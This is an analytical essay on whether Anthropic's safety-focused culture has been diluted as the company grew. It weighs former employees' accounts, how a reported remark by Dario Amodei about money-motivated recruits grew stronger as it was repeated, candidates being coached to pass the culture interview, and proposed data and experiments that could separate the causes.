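*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are a small sample, and they may be unhappy with the company, but the struggle they describe was to be expected. There were a few hundred technical safety researchers worldwide in 2022, so a company of 5,000 had to hire mostly from elsewhere.

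Some of Anthropic's former allies have turned against it. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler told Nolan. He said many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. They may think it careless, or they may only expect it to build the most powerful systems first. Adler has founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, so he knows the community well, but he did not say how many researchers he meant.

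On 19 November, Coxon spoke to more than 100 people who had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. The protest had no visible effect on demand for Anthropic's shares, which closed that day well above the price at which the company had sold them, valuing it at about $1.76 trillion.

In reply to the criticism, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it still held to this vision. The statement did not address the claim that the culture had changed.

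### More recruits who care less

A growing company can attract more people who are concerned about safety even as its staff become less concerned about it on average. Anthropic added about 215 staff in 2023. Suppose 60% of them, or 129 people, came mainly because of its reputation for safety. About 2,650 of its staff in November 2026 had joined in the previous nine months or so. If 10% of those came for the same reason, that would be 265 people, roughly twice as many as in 2023.

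Former employees would notice the falling share of recruits drawn by Anthropic's safety reputation, because it determines what most of their colleagues are like. Critics who say that the reputation speeds up AI should care more about the number of such recruits. The other 2,385 recruits in this example came for the equity, the models or their friends, and most would probably have worked for another frontier developer otherwise. Hiring them makes Anthropic larger but isn't evidence of whether its reputation attracts people.

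The safety reputation that helped build Anthropic now explains much less of why people join it. This change doesn't require anyone to become less sincere, because the company's success brings wealth and prestige, which attract people who would not have applied for the mission alone.

### What did Amodei say about money?

Newspapers in several countries have reported that Dario Amodei is worried about recruits who come for the money. They all seem to go back to an Axios article of 3 August 2026 on the competition for AI researchers. Sina's *Anthropic CEO担忧曝光* (2026), published the next day, names it as the source. Mills returned to the subject for Axios three weeks later and wrote that Amodei had "questioned" whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. She attributed this to one unnamed person.

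The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Sina's headline says that staff work only for money, not for the mission. On 9 August, ifeng's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) attributed to Amodei, in quotation marks, a warning to the company that more and more people were coming for the money. Its headline says that all the newcomers are. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, was more careful and wrote that he had "reportedly" expressed the concern. The evidence is still one person's account of a doubt that Amodei expressed in private, because these articles do not independently confirm it.

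The doubt is still believable, because Anthropic uses its culture interview to test candidates' motives. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the interview did not include this in their time, although posts on Blind, an anonymous website for workers, suggest candidates were already hearing it in 2025.

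An interview like this is easy to pass dishonestly. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and that one coach justifies the price with a salary increase of $200,000. Coaching that costs $5,000 would pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of getting such a job by 2.5 percentage points. ifeng repeats an online story about an applicant who deleted all his posts supporting open-source software, practised calling it a safety risk, and got a job paying $1 million a year. The story is unconfirmed, but the pay would have given him a strong reason to do this.

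As jobs at Anthropic become more valuable, people who do not care about safety have more to gain from sounding as if they do. Statements about the mission in interviews and public announcements are therefore weaker evidence of concern for safety in 2026 than they were in 2021.

### What data would separate the causes?

Anthropic could learn most from its job offer records by comparing acceptance rates for each type of job in the year before and the year after February 2026. Suppose that 85% of safety researchers accepted before the revision and 78% afterwards, while the rate for other engineers rose from 88% to 90%. The company's growing wealth should have attracted both groups, so the safety researchers' rate might also have been expected to rise by 2 points. Its 7-point fall would then mean that something specific to safety researchers lowered their rate by about 9 points.

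A loss of trust in Anthropic should show more clearly in how many candidates accept its job offers than in what it pays them. Mills reports that Anthropic does not negotiate with candidates, so those who trust it less can only accept or refuse an offer, not ask for more money to make up for it.

The comparison would combine the effect of the revised policy with that of the Pentagon dispute, because only days separated them. If the dispute made safety researchers keener to join, the 9 points would understate the damage done by the revision. The numbers may also be too small to rule out chance. If Anthropic made 100 offers to safety researchers each year, acceptances could easily fall from 85 to 78 by chance alone.

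Asking the people who refused would help with the first weakness, especially if an outside researcher did it and promised not to tell Anthropic who said what. The researcher would also have to count those who went to OpenAI separately from those who chose a university or a non-profit, since only the second group would have been new to frontier development had they joined Anthropic. Records of resignations by team and month could show whether safety staff began to leave sooner after they saw the first drafts in 2025.

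Anthropic and its bankers know which investors looked at the May round and declined, and what those investors asked about. If the RSP hardly came up, it can't have affected the price much. Tallinn, Moskovitz and other early backers could say whether the revision made them more or less willing to invest again. Their answers would help explain investment in 2021 more than the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May.

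An experiment could separate the effect of a promise to pause from the effects of other events around the same time. Researchers could show several hundred AI engineers pairs of imaginary job offers that differ at random in salary, shares, the quality of the models, the employer's record of refusing harmful contracts, and whether the employer has made a binding promise to pause. The choices would show how much pay each engineer would give up for the promise alone. If the engineers could also choose a job outside frontier AI, the experiment would show how many would enter the field only because of the promise.
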